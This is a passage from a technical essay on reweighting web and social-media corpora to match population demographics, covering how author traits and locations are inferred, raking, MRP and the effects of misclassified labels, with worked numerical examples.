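Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, ran a more realistic test with 1,384 people who had answered a survey in 2018 and shared their Twitter handles. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, received only the handle and looked up the account on the live web. They identified gender correctly for 78% and 79% of users, better than Claude's 69% from a single post but well below GPT-5's 94% from names alone. These studies used different models, but the choice of users probably explains much of the gap.

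GPT-4o chose the correct age band for 72% of users and o3 for 90%. But one of the four bands ran from 25 to 64, and the median age in the original survey was 33, so answering "25 to 64" every time might have done about as well. The figures for social class (88% for GPT-4o and 65% for o3) have the same problem, because the "middle" group combined three of the survey's five categories. Both models did worse on political orientation, which also had three groups (59% for GPT-4o and 42% for o3).

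The accuracy of o3 on class ranged from 18% to 65%, depending on the wording of the prompt and whether it contained a handle or a link. In a smaller trial with dummy accounts, the models also labelled users whose accounts the platform had suspended, even though only a name and picture were still visible.

An analyst can reduce such guesswork by accepting "unknown" as an answer. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) had two small open models label 279 Twitter users from their bios and recent posts, and kept a label only if both models agreed. This left 13.6% of users without a label for gender, 36.6% without one for political leaning and 48.4% without one for racial or ethnic minority status. Bios seemed to help. The models agreed on minority status for 53% of users with a bio and 40% of users without one, though only 25 users had no bio. The researchers had no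 true labels to check against, so the method's accuracy is unknown. Agreement doesn't establish it, because two models that learned from similar text can easily make the same mistake.

All of these methods raise privacy concerns, because people who post in public have not agreed to let a model guess their race or politics. Alizadeh and colleagues point out that the European Union's data protection law treats automated evaluation of personal characteristics as profiling, with strict rules on transparency, consent and how much data anyone may collect. They worry that advertisers and state-run influence campaigns will use these methods, and recommend that AI companies restrict the capability to approved research. A reweighting project needs less personal data than an advertiser does, because the analyst can delete each author's name and handle after assigning the author to a cell and coding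 their position. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, the one researcher who owned the survey data ran the models and gave the others only scrambled usernames. Inferred traits can still expose people if a cell is very small, such as one that contains a single elderly author in a rural district.

### Where an author lives

To use the World Values Survey as an anchor, an analyst needs to know which country each author lives in. Web addresses are the easiest clue to use. To build the Corpus of Global Language Use, Dunn (2020), in *Mapping Languages*, used country codes in web addresses, such as .ca for Canada, to assign pages to countries. Dunn discarded .com and other addresses that name no country, along with codes such as .ai, .io and .tv, which sites all over the world use for other purposes. Dunn started with 147 billion pages and ended up with 423 billion words from 158 countries.

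Dunn assumes only that a page on a .ca site comes from Canada, whatever the writer's background. This method still leaves out most sites, since only 10.38% of the 10.3 million English sites that Lucy and colleagues collected had a country-specific address. *Global Syntactic Variation in Seven Languages* (2021), a companion to *Mapping Languages*, relies on the same kind of address and warns that .us covers a smaller share of American pages than .nz does of New Zealand's. Unadjusted word counts would therefore underestimate how much Americans write.

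Western Europe has 5.7% of the world's population but supplies 33.6% of the words in Dunn's corpus, while Sub-Saharan Africa supplies 1.4%. Some of this imbalance is real, and some reflects which sites use country codes and how Dunn collected the pages. In an earlier and much smaller version of the corpus, Western Europe supplied only 14.5% of the words. Dunn suggests sampling the corpus in proportion to population, which would balance the countries but not the kinds of people who write within each one.

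The location of a site's server is often just the location of a data centre. For example, a blogger in Nairobi can rent space on a server in Virginia.

Some social media posts carry a geotag, which is a set of coordinates attached by the user's phone. Dunn collected 8 billion words of geotagged tweets for comparison. They are less lopsided than the web pages, with 21% of words from Western Europe and 7% from sub-Saharan Africa. Dunn and Adams (2020) compared both kinds of data with actual populations and found a correlation of 0.60 for Twitter and 0.49 for web pages (*Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora*). A geotag is precise, but it records where someone was when they posted, so a tourist's posts count towards the wrong country. Most users never turn geotagging on.

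People often interact online with others who live nearby, so an analyst can locate other users from the known locations of their contacts. Wang and colleagues did this with a model built from 781 million links between Twitter users. In cross-validation, half of its estimates fell within 7.9 km of the right place, close enough to assign most people to a local district. Ordinary web pages have no such network, though, and Alizadeh and colleagues note that many platforms now limit researchers' access to data or charge for it.

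Spelling and phrasing offer another clue. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, break a text into overlapping runs of two to five words and look up how often each run appears in American and British books. Each run $g$ gets a score:

$$\log_2 \frac{f_{\text{US}}(g)}{f_{\text{UK}}(g)}$$

The score is positive if the run is more common in American books and negative if it is more common in British ones. Runs with a large difference count for more, as do those that contain a known regional variant, such as an *-ise* spelling. The method adds up the evidence for each variety of English and picks the one with the larger total. It was right on 93% of 1,500 news passages, half from HuffPost's US news and half from the BBC's coverage of England.

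News articles are probably easier to classify than most text because editors enforce a house style, and this test had only two possible answers. British spelling does not imply a British writer, since schools, courts and newspapers in India, Nigeria, Australia and New Zealand also adopted British conventions. American spelling is no more reliable. Nayeem and Rafiei found that American forms made up 73% to 87% of the spelling variants they counted in six training corpora, but some of the people who wrote them surely live elsewhere and have picked up American habits or use software that defaults to American spelling.

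Language is the crudest stand-in for country. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a study of datasets for language research, shows that its usefulness varies by language. Among datasets with a known country, 89.2% of the Chinese ones represented China. Brazil and Portugal together accounted for about 69% of the Portuguese ones, and France, Switzerland and Canada for about 63% of the French ones. The United States, the United Kingdom and India together accounted for only about half of the English ones. Migration adds further errors. Dunn's corpus contains 18 million words of Turkish from German sites and 11 million words of Arabic from French ones, and an analyst who relied on language would assign both to the wrong country.

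### The place a text mentions

The places named in a text may not be where its author is, though software now finds these places very well. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) uses place names to assign countries to the captions of web images. Its method has a language model pick out the place names, looks up candidates in a geographical database, and then has the model choose a country, since "Cambridge" could be in England or Massachusetts. On 5,000 captions that the researchers had labelled by hand, 91% of the countries it assigned were correct, and it found 93% of those it should have found. The corresponding figures for a conventional tagger were 76% and 57%.

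Of the image captions that mention a place, 48% refer to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and 3.8% to African countries. These figures describe the places shown in the pictures, not where the caption writers are from, since a caption about a house in Nairobi may come from a resident, a tourist or a photo agency in London.

*Dataset Geography* (2021) takes a similar approach to text. It maps a dataset to countries using the people, places and other things named in it, then compares the result with where the language's speakers live. This is a sensible way to check whether a dataset covers topics that matter to Kenyans, but it would not work for finding Kenyan authors. It would count a British newspaper's report on a Kenyan election as Kenyan and a Kenyan's review of a Hollywood film as American.

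About pages are an exception, because people use them to say where they are. Lucy and colleagues ran place-finding software on websites' about pages and could attach at least one country to 63.2% of sites, six times as many as country-code addresses identify. They checked 200 about pages by hand. Among those sites with a country attached, 79% were from the country the page mentioned most, or had a creator who lived there. Some of the errors probably come from pages that name other countries, such as a company's list of the countries it ships to.

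The same dataset gives the best available indication of how much web text includes usable information about its author. About 63% of its 10.3 million sites name a country, but only about one in five (2 million) belong to an individual who states a role. All of these sites have an about page, so the shares for the web as a whole are presumably lower. Even when authors state a role, their age and sex usually remain unknown. For ordinary web pages, an analyst can often assign a country and little else. Social media profiles usually also reveal gender and give a rough idea of age.

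## Turning inferred authors into weights

Once every author has a label, the remaining steps come from survey statistics and are decades old. We assume for now that all the labels are correct, because wrong labels cause separate problems.

### Cell weights

Let the corpus have $n$ authors, $n_j$ of them in cell $j$, and let $P_j$ be the cell's share of the target population. If the weights average 1 and each author in the cell gets weight $w_j$, the cell makes up $w_j n_j / n$ of the weighted corpus. Setting this equal to $P_j$ gives

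$$w_j = \frac{P_j}{n_j/n}$$

which is the weight in the representative-author average. If $\bar v_j$ is the average position of the cell's authors, that average is

$$R = \frac{\sum_j n_j w_j \bar v_j}{\sum_j n_j w_j} = \sum_j P_j \bar v_j$$

The number of authors in each cell cancels out. It affects how precisely the analyst knows $\bar v_j$, but not the cell's total weight.

The rest of this section uses a corpus of 100 authors, divided by age and education.

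| Cell | Share of corpus | Share of population | Weight | Support for a statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young graduates | 50% | 30% | 0.6 | 80% |
| Young non-graduates | 20% | 20% | 1 | 60% |
| Old graduates | 20% | 20% | 1 | 50% |
| Old non-graduates | 10% | 30% | 3 | 20% |

Support is 64% in the raw corpus and 52% after weighting. To weight texts instead of authors, the analyst divides each author's weight by the number of texts that author wrote.

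The weights do not depend on what anyone wrote, so one set can be used for every question about values in the corpus. *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), a guide to Meta's weighting software of the same name, lists this reuse among the main advantages of weighting.

The formula fails if a cell has no authors, because the corpus share is then zero. Sarig and colleagues give the example of a survey about North America that only reaches people in the United States. Weighting is unlikely to make Americans represent Canadians. Empty cells are normal when an analyst uses many traits. *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (Si, Trangucci and colleagues, 2017) uses a phone survey of New York City with 2,002 respondents and eight traits to weight on, including age, ethnicity, poverty and number of children. Those traits define 48,000 cells, so at least 95% were empty.

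### Raking

Raking needs only the totals for each trait, called its margins, and matches them one trait at a time. In the example, the analyst might know that half the population is young and half are graduates, but not how many people are both. The corpus starts with 70 young authors and 70 graduates.

The analyst first multiplies every young author's weight by 50/70 and every old author's by 50/30, so that each age group makes up half the weighted corpus, as it does in the population. Graduates still make up 69% of the weighted corpus, so the analyst then scales their weights down and non-graduates' weights up. This lowers the young authors' share to 48.9%, so the analyst adjusts for age again.

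| Weighted number of authors | Young graduates | Young non-graduates | Old graduates | Old non-graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| After matching age | 35.7 | 14.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| After matching education | 25.9 | 23.1 | 24.1 | 26.9 |
| After matching age again | 26.4 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 26.4 |

Further rounds change nothing at this precision. Sarig and colleagues say an analyst can stop after a set number of rounds, when every margin is close enough to its target, or when the weights have almost stopped changing. They warn that the order of the traits can matter. An analyst who stops early matches the last trait exactly and the others only roughly.

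Raking estimates support at 52.4%, compared with 52% from the full table. The small error arises because raking multiplies the weights of all young authors by one factor and those of all graduates by another, which preserves the corpus's association between age and education. The corpus has 2.5 graduates for every non-graduate among young authors and 2 among old authors, so the ratio between them is 1.25. In the population it is 2.25, and raking on these margins cannot correct the difference.

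This matters more for subgroups than for the total. Sarig and colleagues advise against using raking weights to study a group such as young adults if a joint table is available. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) recommends raking when only margins exist or when cells are small, but notes that it can produce very large or very small weights.

An analyst can also combine the two methods. The European Social Survey matches the full cross-table of age, gender and education, but only the margin for region. *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (2021) proposes matching the margins exactly and combinations of traits approximately.

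### Multilevel regression and post-stratification

The first stage of MRP fits one regression to all the authors. For a position coded as 1 or 0, a simple version of the model that Gao, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) describe in *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* is

$$\Pr(v_i = 1) = \text{logit}^{-1}\left(\beta_0 + \alpha^{\text{age}} + \alpha^{\text{education}} + \alpha^{\text{country}}\right)$$

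The function $\text{logit}^{-1}$ turns any number into a probability. Each $\alpha$ is an adjustment for the author's category, such as being over 60 or living in Kenya. In the model, the adjustments for a trait come from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a spread estimated from the data. If a category has few authors, its adjustment stays near zero unless the evidence is strong.

The second stage is post-stratification. The model gives a predicted level of support $\hat\theta_j$ for every cell, including empty ones, and the analyst averages the predictions by population share:

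$$\hat\theta = \sum_j P_j \hat\theta_j$$

The borrowing between cells, called partial pooling, is easiest to see in a simpler model without the logit function. Each cell's estimate is then a compromise between its own mean and the mean of a larger group:

$$\hat\theta_j = \frac{n_j}{n_j + k}\,\bar v_j + \frac{k}{n_j + k}\,\bar v_{\text{group}}$$

Here $k$ is the variance of positions within cells divided by the variance between cells. If people within a cell disagree a lot while the cells have similar averages, $k$ is large and the estimate relies heavily on the group's mean. With a within-cell variance of 0.2 and a between-cell variance of 0.05, $k$ is 4. The estimate for a cell with four authors is then halfway between its own mean and the group's, while the estimate for a cell with 96 authors puts 96% of the weight on its own mean.

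The choice of group strongly affects the result. In the example, 20% of the 10 old non-graduates support the statement. If the group is the whole corpus, where support is 64%, their estimate rises to 33%. Pooling all four cells this way and weighting by population share gives 56% instead of 52%, which removes a third of the correction from 64%. The cells that need the largest weights tend to have the fewest authors, so partial pooling pulls them furthest towards the unrepresentative average that the analyst is trying to correct.

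The remedy is to pool each cell towards a prediction for people like its members. A regression on age and education predicts about 25% for old non-graduates, so the estimate for that cell stays between 20% and 25% whatever the value of $k$. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Si, 2022) repeated studies that had found MRP biased and worse than other methods. It found that the traits in one study's model were only weakly related to the outcome, so the model had pulled the cells too close to the overall mean.

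*Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Giordano, Cima and colleagues, 2026) applied both raking and MRP to three survey datasets.

| Quantity | Raw | Raking | MRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| US women married to men who kept their surname | 46.2% | 26.3% | 28.8% |
| Support for same-sex marriage in California, 2004 | 33.3% | 34.5% | 45.7% |
| Support for Biden over Trump, 2020 | 53.9% | 52.2% | 52.2% |

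The surname data came from 4,364 women who answered a survey on Twitter, so they are the closest of the three to a corpus of social media posts. Both methods cut the raw figure by more than 17 points. For California, the choice of method matters more than whether to weight at all. The data were national polls, and raking made the respondents resemble Californians in age, sex, race and education. The MRP model also included the state itself, its religious make-up and its vote for John Kerry. The 11-point gap between the methods probably reflects ways Californians differ from demographically similar people elsewhere. In a web corpus, country could play the same role as state.

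In the surname data, MRP matched the population well on each trait separately but badly on the combination of education and decade of marriage. Raking happened to match that combination, although it was not one of the raking targets. Giordano and colleagues found this by calculating how much each respondent's answer influences the MRP estimate, which gives MRP something close to a set of weights. Such checks are worth running because the usual summary of an MRP analysis does not show which respondents the estimate relies on. MRP also requires a new model for each question, whereas an analyst can compute raking weights once for all questions.

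### When the census has no joint table

Both post-stratification and MRP need the population share of every cell. Statistical agencies often withhold detailed tables for small areas to protect privacy, and censuses cannot cross-tabulate traits they did not ask about.

In the example, suppose the analyst knows each cell's support exactly, and knows that half the population is young and half are graduates. Let $a$ be the unknown share of young graduates. The share of old non-graduates must then also be $a$, and the other two cells must each have a share of $0.5 - a$. Support in the population is

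$$0.8a + 0.6(0.5 - a) + 0.5(0.5 - a) + 0.2a = 0.55 - 0.1a$$

If no young people are graduates, $a$ is 0 and support is 0.55. If all of them are, $a$ is 0.5 and support is 0.50. The margins can't narrow this range. An analyst who assumes that age and education are unrelated sets $a$ to 0.25 and gets 0.525.

The coefficient of $-0.1$ is the difference between two education gaps. Graduates are 20 points more supportive than non-graduates among the young and 30 points more among the old. If old non-graduates supported the statement at a rate of 0.3 instead of 0.2, both gaps would be 20 points, $a$ would cancel out, and support would be 0.55 whatever the joint table. So when the effects of age and education are additive, an analyst needs only the margins. But if a degree raised support by 30 points among the young and lowered it by 30 among the old, the range would be 30 points wide.

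Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, extends this calculation to real surveys. The method takes the cell predictions from an MRP model and finds the lowest and highest estimates that any joint table consistent with the known margins could give. Finding each estimate is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. The analyst can add other facts as constraints, such as that no child under 10 has a doctorate.

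Marbach tested the method on four Swiss referendums in 26 cantons. The census recorded age, gender and education but not party identification, which predicts votes much better. Each canton's election results supplied the margin for party, but not its joint distribution with the census traits. In three of the four referendums, every estimate within the bounds still had a lower average squared error than standard MRP using only the census traits.

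The bounds were only 1.6 points wide on average, partly because the model added the effects of party and the other traits without letting them interact. They had any width at all only because the model added the effects on the logit scale rather than as percentages. When Marbach let the effect of party vary with age, gender and education, the average width rose to 4.6 points. Bounds can therefore be narrow just because the analyst chose a model without interactions.

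In a second test, however, adding the age margin to estimates of support for same-sex marriage in 174 US state senate districts did not clearly improve them. An earlier analysis by Leemann and Wasserfallen had reported a benefit, but Marbach traced it to an indexing error that gave each age group the effect estimated for the next-younger group.

Sometimes the analyst lacks even the margin. *Embedded multilevel regression and poststratification* (Li and Si, 2022) adjusts a survey of food insecurity in New York City for how often people visited agencies that hand out food, which no official source counted. The method, embedded MRP, estimates the missing counts from the sample itself. If the census has a million people in some cell and 30% of the respondents in that cell visit often, the method splits the cell into about 300,000 frequent visitors and 700,000 others.

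Li and Si compared three ways of making the split. The first draws the counts at random using the proportions in the sample, as in this example. The second builds artificial populations by repeatedly resampling the weighted respondents. The third predicts the missing trait with a regression, which also works for cells without respondents but depends more on choosing the right model. All three carry the uncertainty about the counts into the final estimate. In simulations, the methods reduced the bias of ordinary MRP and performed about equally well, though Li and Si generally prefer the resampling method.

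Embedded MRP assumes that the missing trait relates to the known ones in the same way in the sample and the population, which is a strong assumption for a corpus. An analyst could use the method to estimate how many people in each age and sex group are religious, based on the authors who mention a religion. But if religious people post less than others of the same age and sex, the estimate will be too low, and the weights will carry that error into the final figure.

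### The cost of uneven weights

Weighting reduces precision because the estimate comes to depend on fewer people. The statistician Leslie Kish's effective sample size approximates the number of equally weighted authors who would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{n}{1 + CV^2}$$

where $CV$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. *weightflow* (2026), a paper on survey software, gives both forms. In the example, 50 authors have a weight of 0.6, 40 have a weight of 1 and 10 have a weight of 3. The squared weights add up to 148, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 10,000/148, or about 68. The analyst has lost a third of the sample.

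Sarig and colleagues point out that Kish's formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the positions. Analysts choose traits because they are related to the positions, so the formula is only a rough guide. Giordano and colleagues compared the precision of the surname estimates more directly, and their figures imply a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points for raking and 1.6 for MRP. For the raking, they had merged states into four regions so that every category had at least 5% of the respondents, but some respondents still had weights above 30.

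Weighting can greatly reduce the effective sample size even in a web corpus with millions of authors. If 10,000 authors take a position on some question, and only 10 of them belong to a group that makes up 10% of the population, each of those 10 gets a weight of 100 and the effective sample size falls to about 925.

Trimming caps the largest weights. *Health Estimate Differences Between Six Independent Web Surveys* (2023), a comparison of German surveys, set the maximum at 10 and acknowledged that this introduces bias. *Bayes-raking* (2019) explains that the bias arises because the trimmed weights no longer match the population's margins.

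Capping the weights at 10 raises the effective sample size in the example from 925 to about 9,100 and lowers the largest possible standard error from 1.6 points to 0.5. But the group then makes up only 1.1% of the weighted corpus instead of 10%. If its support is 10 points lower than everyone else's, the bias is 0.9 points and trimming reduces the total error. If the difference is 40 points, the bias is 3.6 points and trimming increases the total error. The analyst has only the group's 10 authors to judge which case applies.

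Partial pooling is a less abrupt form of trimming. Si and colleagues describe it as roughly equivalent to moving every weight partway towards 1, by an amount that depends on the data. Like trimming, it can undo a correction that the estimate needs.

### Choosing the traits

Let $\psi$ be a person's chance of appearing in the corpus and $v$ their position. Si gives an approximation for the bias of an unweighted average:

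$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\psi, v)}{\bar\psi}$$

After weighting, only the covariance within cells remains. Weighting on a trait therefore reduces the bias only if the trait predicts both who writes and what they think, as in the first example of young and old authors. A trait that predicts only who writes makes the estimate less precise without reducing the bias, while one that predicts only values can still reduce the variance. For this reason, Si recommends choosing traits mainly for how well they predict the outcome, and secondarily for how well they predict who takes part.

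Education probably meets both conditions for most questions of value. The World Values Survey has the same problem with its own samples. It instructs national teams to correct for differences from the national population, especially in education. IHSN, an international network that catalogues household surveys, reproduces this instruction. According to notes in its catalogue, samples from China, India and Nigeria in early waves of the survey had too few illiterate and rural people. A collection of web pages will surely miss more of these people than trained interviewers going door to door did.

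A trait can be used for weighting only if it is known for both the authors and the population, which rules out many of the best traits. Age and sex are the easiest to obtain, but they often predict values less well than religion or party. The US census does not ask about religion, and an author's education is hard to infer. The categories must also match, since a census count of graduates is of little use if authors are labeled only as "professional" or "other".

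Some traits predict a value too well because they are nearly the same thing as the value. Suppose an analyst labels authors as religious when their posts express faith, weights them to match the religious share in a survey, and then reports what share of the population believes in God. The result mostly repeats the survey's figure. Weighting on religion makes more sense for a question such as how far children should obey their parents, and only if the label comes from something other than the text the analyst is coding.

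### A census or a survey as the source of shares

A census counts nearly everyone, so its population shares have little random error, and it can often supply joint tables of age, sex and region. But it includes few questions and may be years out of date. The World Values Survey records religion, education, age and sex for the same people, so an analyst can build any joint table of these traits.

A national survey may have too few respondents to estimate each cell's share of the population precisely. In a sample of 1,200, a cell that makes up 2% of the population has about 24 people. Even with a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error on that share is about 0.8 percentage points, so the weight could be 40% too high or too low. Dividing the sample by two sexes, four age bands, three levels of education and four religious groups gives 96 cells, with an average of 12 or 13 respondents each.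 Si notes that most applications of MRP treat such shares as exact, which makes their results look more precise than they are.

Combining the two sources usually makes sense. An analyst can take the joint table of age, sex and education from a census, then use the WVS to estimate the religious make-up of each cell, as in embedded MRP but with the survey's respondents in place of the corpus's authors. This avoids assuming that religious people are as likely to post as others, though it still assumes that the survey reached religious and non-religious people equally well within each cell. A large official survey can also replace the census. For example, the European Social Survey takes its population shares from the European Union's Labour Force Survey.

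Taking population shares from the World Values Survey (WVS) makes it a less independent check on the weighted corpus. If the WVS sample underrepresents religious people, the weighted corpus will too, and the two may agree because they have the same error. A second survey would be a better test.

### Weights for a world estimate

A global estimate needs weights between countries as well as within them. The simplest method is to divide each country's share of the world's population by its share of authors, then multiply each author's within-country weight by the result. In Dunn's web corpus, this would give Western European authors a weight of about 0.17 if the number of words were proportional to the number of authors.

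The WVS supplies a weight of this kind. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), the catalogue entry for China, lists a population weight of 458,827 for each of the country's 3,036 respondents. IHSN's entries for Chile and Germany list weights of 18,730 for each of 1,000 respondents and 54,097 for each of 1,528, respectively. One Chinese respondent therefore counts as much as 24 Chilean respondents. In an average over these three countries, China would make up 93% of the total weight, and the 5,564 respondents would have an effective sample size of about 3,470.

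Multiplying China's weight by its number of respondents gives 1.393 billion, the country's whole population, although the survey covers only adults. Weighting by total population favours countries where children make up a larger share. Two countries with 50 million adults each should count equally in a figure for the world's adults, but if one also has 50 million children and the other has 10 million, the first counts 1.67 times as much. An analyst who wants to describe adults should base the weights on adult populations instead.

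Whether to use country weights depends on the question. QoG's *Population Weight*, a note from the Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg, recommends them for averages over a whole multi-country sample but describes them as unnecessary for comparing countries. The average person is a different target from the average country, in which Chile counts as much as China.

Weighting cannot add a country that the survey skipped. According to *new dataset versions* from the European Values Study, a sister survey, the WVS added India to its seventh wave only in the final update of April 2024. World shares computed from earlier releases therefore leave out more than a sixth of the world's population. Combining that wave with the European Values Study extends coverage to 92 countries and regions and more than 156,000 respondents. For the remaining countries, an analyst has to take the shares from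 a census or use those of countries that seem similar.

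## What misclassified authors do to the estimate

Weighting assumes that every author is in the right cell, but inferred labels contain many errors. Errors unrelated to an author's views usually make the correction too small, while errors that depend on those views can move the estimate in either direction, even away from a raw figure that was already right.

### Errors unrelated to views

In the running example, 56 of 80 young authors and 6 of 20 old ones support a statement, and weighting to a population split evenly between young and old should lower support from 62% to 50%. Suppose the analyst has to infer each author's age group with a classifier that is correct for 80% of the authors in each group, whatever their views.

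| Label | Truly young | Truly old | All authors | Supporters | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Young" | 64 | 4 | 68 | 46 | 67.6% |
| "Old" | 16 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 50% |

The 46 supporters in the first row are 70% of the 64 young authors plus 30% of the 4 old ones. Weighting the two labels equally gives an estimate of 58.8%, the average of 67.6% and 50%. This removes 3.2 of the 12 points of bias, about a quarter.

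The classifier labels 68% of authors as young when 80% are, so the analyst corrects for an excess of young authors of 18 points instead of 30. It also mixes the groups, which shrinks the apparent difference in their support from 40 points to 17.6. The correction is the excess multiplied by the difference in support, so it falls from 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to 0.18 × 0.176 = 0.032.

When the population is evenly split and the classifier has the same accuracy $a$ in both groups, the share of the bias that weighting removes is

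$$(2a-1)^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$$

where $p$ is the true share of young authors in the corpus and $q$ is the share with the label "young". A classifier with 90% accuracy would remove 53% of the bias in this example, and one with 95% accuracy would remove 73%. Few classifiers of age come close to either figure.

An analyst who knows the error rates can undo the damage. If $n_y$ and $n_o$ are the true numbers of young and old authors, the two label counts must satisfy

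$$0.8\,n_y + 0.2\,n_o = 68, \qquad 0.2\,n_y + 0.8\,n_o = 32$$

The solution is 80 young authors and 20 old ones. Solving again with the supporter counts, 46 and 16, in place of 68 and 32 gives 56 young supporters and 6 old ones. Support is therefore 70% among young authors and 30% among old ones, and the weighted estimate is 50%, which is correct.

This only works if the error rates are accurate. An analyst who believed the classifier was right 85% of the time would get 54.3%, and one who believed 75% would get 39%. Solving the equations also magnifies random noise, because it means dividing by the difference between 0.8 and 0.2, which shrinks as the classifier gets closer to guessing.

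### Errors that depend on views

Now suppose that support is 50% among both young and old authors. The raw figure of 50% is already right, and reweighting by the authors' true ages would not change it. But this classifier has learned that young people tend to support the statement, so it is more likely to label supporters as young.

| Authors | Number | Chance of the label "young" | Labelled "young" | Labelled "old" |
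|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young supporters | 40 | 90% | 36 | 4 |
| Young opponents | 40 | 60% | 24 | 16 |
| Old supporters | 10 | 40% | 4 | 6 |
| Old opponents | 10 | 10% | 1 | 9 |

Support is 40 out of 65 (61.5%) among authors labeled "young" and 10 out of 35 (28.6%) among those labeled "old". Weighting the two labels equally moves the estimate from an unbiased 50% to about 45%. The bias comes from differential error, meaning misclassification whose rate depends on the values people express.

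An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because the classifier is right about 75% of the young authors and 75% of the old ones. Using that 75% in the equations above makes the estimate worse, giving 55 young supporters and −5 old ones, for a weighted estimate of 22%. A negative count is obviously wrong, but a milder case might produce a wrong answer that looks plausible. The analyst needs separate error rates for supporters and opponents, which recover the true numbers exactly.

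Differential error is likely whenever an analyst infers an author's age and position from the same words. In the extreme case, the classifier labels every supporter "young" and every opponent "old". Support is then 100% under one label and 0% under the other, so the weighted estimate equals the share of young people in the population. If that share is 50%, the estimate is 50% even when 90% of the authors support the statement.

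For a similar reason, Pagan and colleagues call inferring demographics from social media "noisy and potentially circular." They therefore used authors who had reported their own traits in their study of how language models recommend tweets.

Without such data, an analyst can infer an author's age from a name or picture and use the text only to code the author's position. Wang and colleagues' M3 classifier suits this approach because it ignores tweets, but it does read bios, where people sometimes state their politics. Inferring age from a person's writing on other subjects should also help, but only partly, since views on different subjects tend to be correlated.

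### Probabilities instead of labels

Most classifiers can also give the probability that an author belongs to each group. An analyst can turn these probabilities into hard labels by assigning each author to one group, usually the most likely one, or can count each author partly in every group. With partial counting, an author with a 70% chance of being young counts as 0.7 of a young person and 0.3 of an old one.

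This does not change the estimate in the first example, although it seems like a better way to handle uncertainty. An author labeled "young" has a 94% chance of being young (64 out of 68), and one labeled "old" has a 50% chance of being old. Splitting the authors accordingly gives the correct group sizes, 80 and 20. But estimated support is 64.1% among the young and 53.5% among the old, so the average is still 58.8%. The error remains because every author labeled "old" counts half in each group, although 70% of the supporters with that label are young and 70% of the opponents are old.

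Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) worked out the general result in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, a paper about measuring racial disparities in lending. Let $Z$ be the evidence used to infer the group, such as an address, and $v$ the outcome. With enough data, the error in the estimated average for group $u$ approaches

$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbb{1}\{\text{group}=u\},\, v \mid Z)\right]}{\Pr(\text{group}=u)}$$

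The error disappears if, among people for whom the classifier has the same evidence, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. This assumption is strange when weighting a corpus by age, because if age were related to people's views only through that evidence, the analyst could weight by the evidence instead.

Hard labels can exaggerate a difference between groups as well as shrink it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, two neighbourhoods have 100 loan applicants each. Group A makes up 70% of the applicants in the rich neighbourhood and 30% in the poor one, and the rest are in group B. The lender approves every applicant from the rich neighbourhood and none from the poor one, so the true gap in approval rates between the groups is 40 points. Hard labels assign everyone in the rich neighbourhood to A and everyone in the poor one to B, which gives a gap of 100 points. Weighting applicants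 by their probability of belonging to each group gives the correct 40 points, because the lender's decision depends only on the neighbourhood.

In a second example, the lender favours group B within each neighbourhood but approves more applicants from the rich neighbourhood. The true gap is 10 points, but the estimate is 46 points with hard labels and 18 with probabilities. On real mortgage applications, Chen and colleagues found that hard labels generally overstated disparities and probabilities tended to understate them. The size of the overstatement varied a lot with the cut-off for assigning a label. The choice of method has practical consequences, since an American regulator used estimates of borrowers' race to support a $98 million fine against a car-loan company.

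### Inferring race from names

Those estimates came from Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the standard way to infer race in the United States from a surname and an address. It multiplies three census figures: race $r$'s share of the population, the share of that race with surname $s$, and the share of that race living in place $g$.

$$\Pr(r \mid s, g) = \frac{\Pr(r)\,\Pr(s \mid r)\,\Pr(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} \Pr(r')\,\Pr(s \mid r')\,\Pr(g \mid r')}$$

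Suppose a group makes up 20% of a country, and 0.4% of its members have a certain surname and 2% live in a certain district. For the other 80% of the country, the figures are 0.1% and 1%. Multiplying the three proportions gives 0.000016 for the group and 0.000008 for everyone else, so a person in that district with that surname has a two-thirds chance of belonging to the group.

BISG assumes that the census tables are right for the people in the study, and that surname and location are unrelated within a race. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) explains how broad categories break the second assumption. The US census counts people of Chinese and Indian origin as one race, but an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the east of the country.

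Even perfect BISG probabilities leave the problem that Chen and colleagues identified. McCartan and colleagues propose a way around it called BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation). It assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and place. White voters called Smith, for instance, should be no more likely to be Democrats than White voters called Thomas who live nearby. The average outcome for each surname is then a mixture of the racial averages in known proportions:

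$$\Pr(v=1 \mid s, g) = \sum_r \Pr(v=1 \mid r, g)\,\Pr(r \mid s, g)$$

Every surname supplies one such equation, and there are far more surnames than races, so an analyst can solve for the racial averages. The first example works the same way if the classifier's label takes the place of the surname:

$$0.941\,\mu_y + 0.059\,\mu_o = 67.6\%, \qquad 0.5\,\mu_y + 0.5\,\mu_o = 50\%$$

The solution is 70% for the young and 30% for the old. BIRDiE's assumption about surnames is equivalent to assuming that classification errors are unrelated to views.

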